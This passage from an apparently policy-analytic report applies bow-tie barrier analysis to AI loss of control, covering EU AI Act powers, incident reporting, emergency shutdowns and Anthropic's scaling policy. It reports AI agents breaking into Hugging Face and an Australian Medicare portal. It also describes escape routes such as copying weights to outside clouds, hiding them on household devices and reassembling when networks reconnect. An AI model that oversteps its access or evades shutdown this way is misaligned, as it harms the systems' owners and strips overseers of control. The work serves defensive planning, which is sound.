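Much of what the Commission knows comes from the developers. They must report incidents at once, according to *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* from the Swiss financial news site cash.ch. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying, at the end of July 2026, that both companies had told the Commission about hacking by their models before the public heard of it. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three other organisations. The Commission learned of these break-ins only after they had happened.

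The Commission can also demand information under Article 91 of the Act. Each request must state its purpose, list what the Commission wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI means general-purpose AI) dates them to 24 August, but both dates are at least three weeks after the powers began. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another, according to Mondaq, asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. On 11 October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies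 from more than 30 companies.

Regulators can get some information without going through a developer's management. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes a confidential tool for whistleblowers, 38 additional staff for the AI Office and a power to interview company employees during investigations. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, also mentions a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models.

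Testing a model is the most direct way to find out whether it is dangerous, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out detailed rules for this. Evaluators may ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that runs it, up to the level that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This helps keep the evaluation independent, because a developer that cannot see the tests will find it harder to prepare a model for them.

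The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work. It must consider any contract an expert had with the developer during at least the previous 12 months. It can appoint members of its scientific panel without a separate call for applicants, which should save time. Developers must give access "without undue delay" and within a time limit that the Commission sets for each case. The regulation gives no standard number of days.

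#### Who decides, and what the Commission can order

The Commission can decide by either of two routes, and the ordinary one leads to a fine. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and must allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*, a copy of the legal text, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

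The urgent route is more like a shutdown. The Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the EU market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the developer appears to have broken the Act, rather than full proof. It therefore could not use this route against a dangerous model whose developer has complied with every duty.

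| Function | What the Commission can do | How long it may take |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Receive an incident report | Developers must report at once, but they have to notice the incident first |
| Detect | Demand documents | Each request has its own deadline; the Commission was still reviewing the first replies after six or seven weeks |
| Detect | Test the model | Each decision sets its own time limit for access, and the tests take further time |
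| Decide | Find an apparent infringement and order urgent measures | The provision sets no deadline |
| Decide | Send preliminary findings and hear the developer | At least 21 days for the reply alone |
| Act | Keep the model off the EU market | Depends on how quickly the developer complies |
| Act | Impose a fine | Only after the ordinary procedure |

#### How the chain compares with the threats

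The developer in the running example has only hours to stop its AI system before the top event occurs. The ordinary procedure allows 21 days for a reply, so it cannot prevent that event. An urgent order might be quicker, but the Commission would have to show that it can issue one within hours, at night if necessary, and that the developer would comply as quickly.

A bigger difficulty than speed is that keeping a model off the market addresses none of the three threats in the example. Internal use, a badly isolated test and theft can all happen with a model that was never on the market, so the top event could still happen even if the Commission worked perfectly.

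Under the regulation, interim measures may "include" a market ban, which leaves room for other orders, perhaps a halt to a dangerous test. Whether the Act covers such tests is disputed. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption exempts testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from a test environment. Arab48 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The AI Office has accordingly asked developers whether their models can break out of the environments they run in. If the lawyers are right, the chain could detect an unsafe test but be unable to act, because the Commission would have no apparent infringement on which to base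 an order.

The Commission is more plausibly a barrier on a different line, where the threat is that a developer releases in the EU a model that helps users make biological weapons. Suppose the developer announces the release 60 days ahead. The Commission obtains access in 10 days, tests the model for 25, and takes 10 more to decide, and its order takes effect 5 days later. This takes 50 days in total, so if the tests reveal an apparent infringement, the order stops the release. With only 30 days' notice, the order would take effect 20 days after the release. These durations are invented, but an analyst needs to know the real ones, and the notice period, before drawing the Commission as a barrier.

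That line needs the words "in the EU" because a preventive barrier must stop its threat completely, and the Commission cannot stop a release in the United States. If the model is already on sale, an order to withdraw it could be a mitigating barrier, which only has to succeed partially. The order would achieve little if people had already downloaded the model's weights.

Fines and requests for documents go elsewhere in the diagram. A fine cannot stop a model, but it is a degradation control because the prospect of one gives a developer a reason to keep its own barriers working. A request for documents is also a degradation control if it leads the developer to check its test environment. A single box marked "EU AI Act" would not show how these powers differ from the market order.

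The diagram should also show whether anyone knows that the order works. CCPS and EI distinguish a barrier's designed strength from its condition on a given day, and propose colouring the barrier by its condition: green for effective, yellow for partly effective, red for not effective and white for no information. Black is optional and marks a barrier that someone has switched off. Until the Commission uses or rehearses an urgent order, the diagram should show it in white, however strong the regulation's wording.

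### Two state laws, an accord and a company rule

Several American measures do less well on the same test. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of establishing that it has occurred. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as Forbes reported in *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). The last row in the table is a frontier developer's own rule against releasing a model that fails a safety threshold.

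| Measure | Detect | Decide | Act | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor, once a year | An audit finding does not itself decide anything | An audit stops no model | Degradation control from 2028, because an audit can reveal that a developer's barriers have decayed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer reports an incident | A report does not itself decide anything | A report stops no model | Degradation control from 2027; a report could also start a mitigating barrier if it reached someone able to intervene |
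| White House accord | Internal controls and external auditor | Board committee, if it has authority over launches | No one outside the company can compel a halt | None by itself; a degradation control in any company that carries it out |
| Developer's release rule | Safety test | Comparison with a threshold fixed in advance | Developer withholds the model | Preventive barrier against a dangerous release, if the result binds management; no place in the running example |

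An annual audit is far too slow to stop an incident. A fault that appears at a random moment between two audits will be present for six months on average before an auditor could find it. The audit is still useful as a degradation control, because the purpose of such a control is to find faults. Similarly, a plant may test a shutdown valve once a year without expecting the test to catch a leak.

The 72-hour report has a similar limitation. In the running example, the developer may have lost control long before the report is due, so the report cannot prevent the top event. It could still help afterwards, because copies of an AI system might persist on outside computers for weeks, and a three-day delay would leave time to look for them. But someone other than the person who files the report must have the means to remove the copies, and the analyst has to name that person before drawing a barrier.

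The accord shows that having an external auditor is not enough to make a measure a barrier. The auditor may find the same fault under the accord as under a state law, but under a voluntary arrangement the company can ignore the finding or leave. A measure that works only with the consent of the company it should restrain cannot stop that company by itself.

The release rule is voluntary too, but it comes closer to being a barrier than either state law does. The developer runs the test, has the result and controls the servers, so it can complete all three steps without asking anyone. Legal force is necessary when one institution decides and another acts, but here the developer does both.

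However, the rule has to meet strict conditions. The threshold must be set before the test, because a limit that managers choose after seeing the score doesn't constrain them. If they can waive the result, the rule is only advice. The test must also be able to detect the dangerous behaviour, and someone outside the product team should be able to check afterwards that the company followed the rule. Even then, the company is judging a product it hopes to make money from. Virkkunen, quoted by cash.ch, sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will release products without enough testing.

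The release rule does not belong in the running example because all three threats arise before release. A developer could change that by refusing to use a model internally until it passes the test. The line for threat 1 would then have to start at training for the test to count as a barrier.

State laws would help support such a rule. A yearly audit could check that the developer had applied its threshold, and requiring the developer to publish its safety framework would make it harder to change the threshold quietly.

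### What the 2024 survey of experts measured

Before any of these measures applied, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked specialists which ones they expected to work. Their study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, began with a literature review. Fifteen people at a conference in California rated an early list of 37 measures, which the researchers cut to 27. They then approached 303 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Seventy-six (25 per cent) completed the survey, and another 29 started it but did not finish.

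The experts rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination. The table gives results for five measures, with the range across the four risks.

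| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would effectively reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audit before deployment | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk, set by a third party | 51–78% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts put third-party audits among the ten measures they chose. At least 91 per cent considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. Support was weaker for measures that relied on a company's internal processes without independent oversight, which the researchers attribute to concern about conflicts of interest.

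These results show what a group of specialists believed in the summer of 2024 about models such as GPT-4o. They do not show how well any measure performs as a barrier, partly because the experts were asked to assume that each measure was legally required, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Those assumptions were sensible for comparing the ideas behind the measures, but an analyst who draws a barrier needs to find out whether they hold. If, for example, each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the probability that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A measure that would halve the risk when all three hold, and do nothing otherwise, would then reduce it by about a quarter on average.

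The 91 per cent score for incident reporting means that 91 per cent of the experts agreed with a statement about it, not that it prevents 91 per cent of incidents. All those experts might have had a small reduction in mind. Uuk and colleagues add that agreeing with a statement did not mean endorsing the measure, because the survey left out most of the costs.

The measures would also rank differently under the bow-tie test. Incident reports, audits and whistleblowers supply information that somebody else has to use. A risk assessment is meant to inform a decision that someone still has to make and enforce. The threshold for intolerable risk, which has the lowest scores in the table, is the only one of the five whose description contains a complete chain. The company monitors the model against a limit set by an outside body and prepares to halt development and deployment immediately if the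 model crosses it. The experts may have had good reasons to prefer the other measures, since a threshold is useless if nobody can measure the risk. But a team that took its barriers from the top of the ranking would have no way to stop a danger once it had been detected.

Two features of the survey make its results harder to apply to the running example. Its four risks did not include loss of control, although more than a third of the respondents worked on AI safety, and some participants complained that it gave them no specific scenarios for judging a measure, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen. The sample also had little practical experience, with about six of the 76 respondents coming from industry.

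The incidents of 2026 provide some later evidence, though from only two companies. OpenAI and Anthropic shared information with the Commission before the public knew, which is roughly what the experts' top-rated measure requires, but by then the models had already broken into other organisations' systems. The assumption of good execution also held up poorly. Constantin, citing a Euronews report that The Next Web had not independently verified, writes that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

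Uuk and colleagues call for data on incident rates and safety outcomes to replace opinion. Regulators could collect some of this data for emergency powers without waiting for incidents. If a regulator held 20 unannounced exercises and its order reached the developer too late in three of them, the estimated probability of failure on demand for that part of the chain would be 15 per cent. The estimate would be rough, and real emergencies would probably go worse than exercises, but it would measure the regulator's performance, which a survey of experts cannot do.

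## What can still limit the harm after control is lost?

Developers, infrastructure companies and governments can still limit the harm after control is lost, but each has limited time to act, and that time may run out before any of them notices the loss of control. At the end of 2026, most of the mitigating barriers in place are ordinary measures not designed for AI, such as closing a cloud account or running a power plant by hand. Most measures designed for a loss of control over AI are only proposals.

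### How to trace an escalation path

An escalation path shows how much time each mitigating barrier has to work. The analyst starts at the top event, chooses one consequence and lists the steps between them. The analyst then estimates the time between steps and marks the last point at which each barrier could still limit the harm. Touzet and colleagues likewise want estimates of AI risk to be based on the logical links between steps.

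*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides one route to extinction into five steps: real-world effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention, a civilisation-scale catastrophe and failed recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole route. For example, a test in which a model copies its own weights does not show that the copy could find a computer powerful enough to run on.

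The tables below trace two consequences of the running example. All times are invented and are measured from the top event, when the developer has failed to stop the AI system within the time limit.

**Path to persistent copies on outside computers**

| Time | Step | Barrier that must work before this step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | AI system obtains the login details of an outside cloud account | None |
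| 1 day | It finishes copying its weights to that account | Developer cuts the connection |
| 2 days | The first outside copy starts running | None |
| 7 days | Copies run at other cloud companies in several countries | First cloud company closes the account |
| 30 days | Copies have hidden their weights on devices that nobody has listed | Operators and governments in all the countries act together |

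**Path to infrastructure damage**

| Time | Step | Barrier that must work before this step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | AI system enters an electricity company's office network | None |
| 10 hours | It reaches the network that controls the substations | Company separates the two networks |
| 12 hours | It sends commands that disconnect the substations | Developer suspends the system, or the company switches to manual control |
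| 13 hours | A region loses power | None |
| 3 days | Hospital generators run out of fuel | Company restores power, or someone delivers fuel |

Detection, decision and action must all finish before the last useful point, as with a regulator's order. A cloud company that needs one day to close an account must hear about the copies before day 6. An electricity company that needs three hours to separate its networks must hear within seven hours. The team should use the shortest credible time between steps, because average times would make a barrier look adequate even when a fast incident could leave too little time for it to work.

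The same barrier can have different deadlines on different paths. Suspension by the developer must happen within a day on the first path and within 12 hours on the second. If the top event began with a thief running stolen weights, suspension is too late, because the weights have already been copied. A bow tie has a single right half for all its threats, so the analyst has to add this exception as a note.

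### Detection

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards typical of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it failed to get non-public data from one Australian government agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The agent opened non-public files on 18 June (early morning on 19 June in Australia). It used the public reporting page to run instructions on the server, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file.

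Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed when an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare web portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company found the break-in during a review begun after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. Without the attack on Hugging Face, discovery might have taken even longer. The Australian investigation is also examining why the government's systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

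OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records or kept its access to the server. The break-in seems to have ended within about an hour, so it probably falls short of the running example's top event. It is still a useful test of detection. It shows that a developer can search its old records for unauthorised actions, but not that the developer can spot them in time to respond.

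Work on emergency response has often concentrated on what happens after detection. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for catastrophic losses of control but leaves detection outside its scope. Gruetzemacher argues that the response should still work effectively when detection is poor. That might be true of a barrier that is always on, such as a permanent limit on outgoing traffic, but it cannot be true of a shutdown that somebody has to order, because they have to know about the incident first.

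### Suspension by the developer

A developer can already switch off an AI system that runs on the developer's own servers. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by the severity of the incident, and this measure belongs to Class 0, in which the response disrupts at most one data centre. He proposes automatic kill switches, limits on how fast an AI system may make decisions, and points at which it must wait for a person. If the kill switch is compromised, the system should disconnect by default.

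He recommends different responses to accidents and to adversaries. An accident might involve many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. For this he proposes circuit breakers, which trip automatically and are easy to reset, like the trading halts on stock exchanges or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. An adversarial system works against the response, so he proposes a series of increasingly severe measures, each of which stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

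Gruetzemacher argues that developers and governments could introduce circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically because they measure prices continuously and set in advance the size of fall that triggers a halt. A limit on outgoing data could work in the same way, but there is no comparable measure of whether an AI agent is acting within its authorisation. The Medicare agent, for example, was doing the research that OpenAI had asked for, and only its method was unauthorised.

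### Notice to victims and authorities

OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, about four weeks after recording the incident and 12 weeks after the break-in. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Information Age found that the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

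Such a delay leaves less time for every later barrier, because none of their operators can start until someone tells them. On the path to persistent copies, the latest deadline is day 30. If the developer took as long as OpenAI did to discover the problem, every deadline in both tables would pass before it sent any warning. Even if it noticed immediately, waiting another four weeks to send the warning would leave operators and governments only a day or two to find copies in several countries. On the infrastructure path, waiting for the daily email check would give the region enough time to lose power.

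The delay also did practical harm in Australia, because the weakness in the portal was still there in September and anyone else who had discovered it could have used it throughout the summer. Information Age reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the incident's impact "relatively minor". But the harm stayed small because the agent was looking for statistics and stopped, and no mitigating barrier contributed to that.

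Developers must report incidents to the European Commission at once, and New York's 72-hour reporting rule starts in January 2027. Neither rule ensures that the organisation whose computers are under attack is warned. Australia set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI incidents, and its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A staffed contact point at each major developer and each national cyber security agency would help, because warnings would not have to wait in a public inbox.

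### Action by cloud and network operators

Once a copy of an AI system runs outside the developer's servers, the companies that supply its computers and connections are in the best position to stop it. They already close customers' accounts and block harmful traffic to fight ordinary cybercrime. Gruetzemacher's proposed Class 1 measures go further and include shutting down groups of computers or whole cloud regions, cutting parts of the network, and disabling autonomous robots. He notes that these measures assume the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. That would not be true of copies spread across home computers.

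He also thinks an incident that cannot be contained at one data centre will probably involve many copies or cooperating systems, so closing two or three more data centres is unlikely to be enough. This makes the period before the first copies spread especially valuable. Gruetzemacher calls it the "self-exfiltration window", when a highly capable AI system has become independent but has no backup infrastructure.

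Gruetzemacher argues that containing an AI system's copies and removing them are separate tasks, and that operators should not lift a shutdown until they have removed the threat. In Gruetzemacher's scenario, a system has divided its weights among thousands of household devices and left a program there that follows the news. When reports appear that operators are reconnecting their networks, the program reassembles the system. An analyst can show this in the diagram by recording who decides when to reconnect and what evidence they need.

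Some proposed methods of removing a rogue AI system carry their own risks. One, which Gruetzemacher takes from work at the RAND Corporation, is to use another AI system to hunt and destroy it. He accepts that this second system would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. A developer that released it would create a second hazard of the same kind.

### Government emergency powers

Governments have some emergency powers that could apply to AI, but they wrote few of them with AI in mind. The European Commission can order urgent measures against a model on the EU market, subject to the limits on infringement and timing described earlier. In the United Kingdom, a more general law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting energy or communications. Ministers could perhaps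 use it to close a data centre if they knew which one to close and how to reach its operator.

Gruetzemacher proposes explicit authority to shut down AI systems across whole sectors, network divisions prepared in advance, and emergency control over computing power. His most severe measures (Class 2) include shutting down electricity supplies and industrial production. He recommends reserving these for an imminent loss of human power over the future, because the resulting loss of medical care, food and water could harm billions of people.

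A barrier of this kind can itself cause a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials order a Class 2 shutdown whenever they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the threat is real. They would be wrong nine times out of ten, and each mistake would do enormous harm. If they wait until they are 95 per cent sure, it may be too late for a shutdown to contain the AI system. Gruetzemacher therefore considers automatic circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, except in extreme cases where people can no longer carry out containment themselves.

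### Contact across borders

An AI system that copies itself into another country may be out of reach for the government that first detects it. The United States and China took a step towards dealing with this in September 2026. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from the Chinese government, which refers to AI where the American statement uses President Trump's term "super intelligence".

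The channel does not appear to be working yet. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements up to 17 November did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after a warning. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as an aim of the talks (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* mentions a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports a more specific result, an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. On a bow-tie diagram, the channel should be coloured white, which means that no information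 is available.

Specialists disagree about which incidents should trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggests issuing one when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. An incident like the Medicare break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo's lower threshold would give earlier warning, but it would also produce more false alarms and disclose more sensitive information to a rival.

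Triolo adds that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. If the portal had been in China, officials in Washington would probably have had nothing to pass on until OpenAI told them, even with a fast line between the governments.

A message also doesn't stop an AI system, so the channel can be only part of a barrier against persistent copies. The channel could be more effective against a consequence that the running example leaves out, in which a government mistakes an accident for an attack and retaliates. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the lack of shared criteria makes this mistake possible. An explanation from the other side could be enough to prevent retaliation if the recipient believes it.

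### The capacity of society to keep functioning

The last barriers on the infrastructure path don't require anyone to find or defeat the AI system. For example, hospitals have generators, and some companies can run their equipment by hand. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for more measures that reduce the harm from AI capabilities that have already spread. It divides these into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. An electricity company could avoid some attacks by keeping its control network off the internet, defend against others by switching to manual control, and remedy the damage by restoring power.

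Gruetzemacher proposes backup power and more secure supplies of food and medicine partly because officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they know people can live through it. Food reserves are therefore both a mitigating barrier against the loss of supplies and a degradation control for the government's emergency powers, because they reduce the hesitation that could delay an order.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides defences against extinction into three layers, one of which is resilience. These layers overlap with the two sides of a bow tie but do not match them exactly.

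| Layer | Purpose | Example for AI | Place on the bow tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stop a catastrophe from starting | Isolate the test network; cut off a runaway AI system before it does damage | Left, and the earliest part of the right |
| Response | Stop a catastrophe from becoming global | Remove copies from cloud services; separate networks | Right |
| Resilience | Stop a global catastrophe from killing everyone | Keep food and water available without the usual infrastructure | Far right |

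The differences arise because a bow tie divides its barriers at the loss of control, whereas the first layer of the three-layer model ends where a catastrophe begins. Gruetzemacher uses "resilience" more broadly, to include securing infrastructure so that an AI system cannot take it over. Much of that would count as prevention or response in the three-layer model.

Extinction requires all three layers to fail, so its probability is:

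P(prevention fails) × P(response fails, given that prevention failed) × P(resilience fails, given that both failed)

If the three values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, which are invented here, their product is 0.01, or one in 100. Halving any of them halves the product. The next pound is therefore best spent on the layer where a given proportional reduction is cheapest, and a neglected layer may well offer cheap improvements. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers.

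The model fits extinction better than it fits the running example's third consequence, a permanent loss of human control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future and still survive in material comfort. Stored food would not help people regain control in that case. They would need institutions that could still make decisions and infrastructure they could run without the AI system.

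### The argument about a superhuman adversary

Many people doubt that the mitigating barriers on the right half of the diagram would work against an AI system far more capable than its opponents. Such a system could foresee the planned response, hide until it was ready, and disable the barriers before anyone used them. The second and third values in the formula above would then be close to 1, and money spent on response and resilience would achieve almost nothing. Gruetzemacher partly accepts this. He separates losses of control where recovery is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible", and plans a response only for the former.

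The main reason harm might still be limited is that the first AI systems to escape control may be weak or have few resources. Gruetzemacher describes a "nuisance rogue" that resists shutdown but lacks the skill or access that would make it hard to contain. He also suggests that an AI system that expects its developer to replace it soon might take significant risks, which could mean acting before it was ready. Even a very capable system needs electricity, computers and network connections. If people controlled physical switches for these, some situations that would otherwise be impossible to contain could instead be extremely costly to contain.

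This reply gives good reason to prepare for limited incidents, but its support is weaker than it may seem. Nobody contained the Medicare agent, even though it was limited. The physical argument depends on people noticing the problem while they still control the switches and being willing to use them despite the damage. Gruetzemacher also suggests that strong defences would deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, but this is speculative because it depends on how the system would weigh its chances.

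The value of the right half also depends on which systems cause most of the expected harm. Suppose nine out of ten losses of control involve limited systems, and mitigating barriers contain 80 per cent of those but none of the others. The barriers would then contain 72 per cent of all incidents. But if limited systems caused only 10 per cent of the expected harm, containing 80 per cent of their harm would reduce the total by only 8 per cent. An analyst should therefore draw the right half twice, once for an AI system like the Medicare agent and once for a system that anticipates the response, and include in the second version only the barriers that would still work.

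## How can the factors that weaken an institutional barrier be found?

An institutional barrier works only while the people who operate it have what they need. An analyst can therefore look for degradation factors by listing those needs and asking which could go unmet. Companies often skip this check even for hardware. *Methodology for Evaluation of Management of Safety Barries for Major Hazard Accidents*, which concerns the process industries, reports that people normally take safety barriers for granted and assume they work well.

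### A procedure for two analysts

The procedure takes one barrier at a time.

1. Describe the barrier in one sentence that names the threat, the condition that triggers a response, the people who respond and the time they have.
2. Split the response into detect, decide and act, and write down who performs each function.
3. For each function, ask whether those people have information, legal authority, competent staff, money, time, motivation and freedom from conflicting interests. This makes 21 questions.
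4. Where a need could fail, describe the failure as something a person could observe. "Lack of resources" is too vague, but "two of the five testing posts are empty" will do. Each entry is a candidate degradation factor.
5. Remove what does not belong. A condition that could cause the top event on its own is a threat. If the operators have never had something essential, the barrier is not yet in place, which is different from being weak.
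6. For each remaining factor, choose an indicator, a limit that calls for a response, and a degradation control that a particular person will carry out.

Analysts need to ask about motivation and conflicting interests separately because the remedies differ. An inspector who thinks the tests are pointless lacks motivation, and seeing what problems the tests have caught might help. If an inspector hopes to work for the developer next year, that is a conflicting interest, and somebody else should do the inspection.

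Two analysts should answer the questions separately and then compare lists. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many factors both have missed, using the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose the first analyst finds nine factors, the second finds eight, and six are on both lists. Together they have found 11. The second analyst found six of the first one's nine, or two-thirds. If her eight factors are also two-thirds of all there are, the total is 12 and one is still missing. The true total is probably higher, because both analysts will notice the obvious factors and both may overlook the obscure ones.

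### What research on barrier audits tested

The list of needs builds on ARAMIS, a European research project on accident risks at industrial plants. Its researchers used bow ties to describe accident scenarios and then audited how well a company managed its barriers, including its staff's competence, how it handled conflicts, its maintenance and inspection, and its procedures. Shortcomings in these areas raise a barrier's probability of failure on demand by an amount that depends on the type of barrier. For example, poor operator training makes an alarm response less reliable but does not affect a blast wall, for which missed inspections matter more.

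Guldenmund, Hale and others described the development of the audit technique in 2006. *Development Of Barrier-oriented Audit Protocols And Safety Culture Questionnaires* (Duijm, Andersen and colleagues, 2005) had reported results from a few Dutch and Danish test sites. Trials of that size can show that auditors are able to use a method and that it finds problems. Showing that a poor score predicts barrier failures would require comparing scores with failures at many plants over several years. The audit's developers Hale, Guldenmund and Goossens examine it critically in *Auditing Resilience in Risk Control and Safety Management Systems* and ask whether anyone can assess an organisation's resilience before an accident happens.

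Regulators have run similar audits. Hurst and Ratcliffe, in *Development and Application of a Structured Audit Technique*, derived audit questions for Britain's Health and Safety Executive from research findings and a model of how management failings lead to losses. In Norway, the offshore safety regulator Havtil audited a drilling rig and its operator. Havtil's *Songa Management AS Songa Dee major accident risk and barrier management* lists breaches in how the company managed its barriers and maintenance. This shows that an outside auditor can find faults in management as well as equipment.

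All this work concerns industrial plants, so it cannot show that the seven needs are the right ones for a regulator or an AI developer. The list includes legal authority to cover barriers in which one institution decides and another has to act.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a rule that was close to a preventive barrier against the threat that training would produce a model too dangerous for the company's safeguards. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safety procedures.

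Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out all three functions. Staff tested models against capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon. A model that reached a threshold needed stronger safeguards, such as those of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards were adequate. If they were not, the company could adopt interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

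The policy also had an escape clause. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the clause had broadened since 2023, when it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

#### What replaced it

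Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the general commitment to pause. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which for now means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

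- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

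Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, or if Anthropic cannot tell whether one is. A competitor's position was a degradation factor under version 2.2, because it might have led the company to relax a rule that was in force, but under version 3.0 it helps determine whether there is a rule at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic has a clear lead in 30 per cent of the cases where a pause is needed, and that all its rivals are demonstrably safe in another 10 per cent. The promises then cover 40 per cent of cases. If they work nine times out of ten when they apply, they stop the threat in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 per cent of cases, so the probability of failure on demand is 64 per cent.

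Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, and it promised to keep the ASL-3 ones for chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. As degradation controls, it added a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. According to Anthropic's log (2026), the company clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This freedom is not a barrier, because no stated condition obliges anyone to use it.

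#### The factors and their indicators

This example applies the procedure to a general rule that a developer must pause when its safeguards are inadequate. The table leaves out needs that raise no separate problem.

| Function and need | Degradation factor | Indicator | Possible degradation control |
|---|---|---|---|
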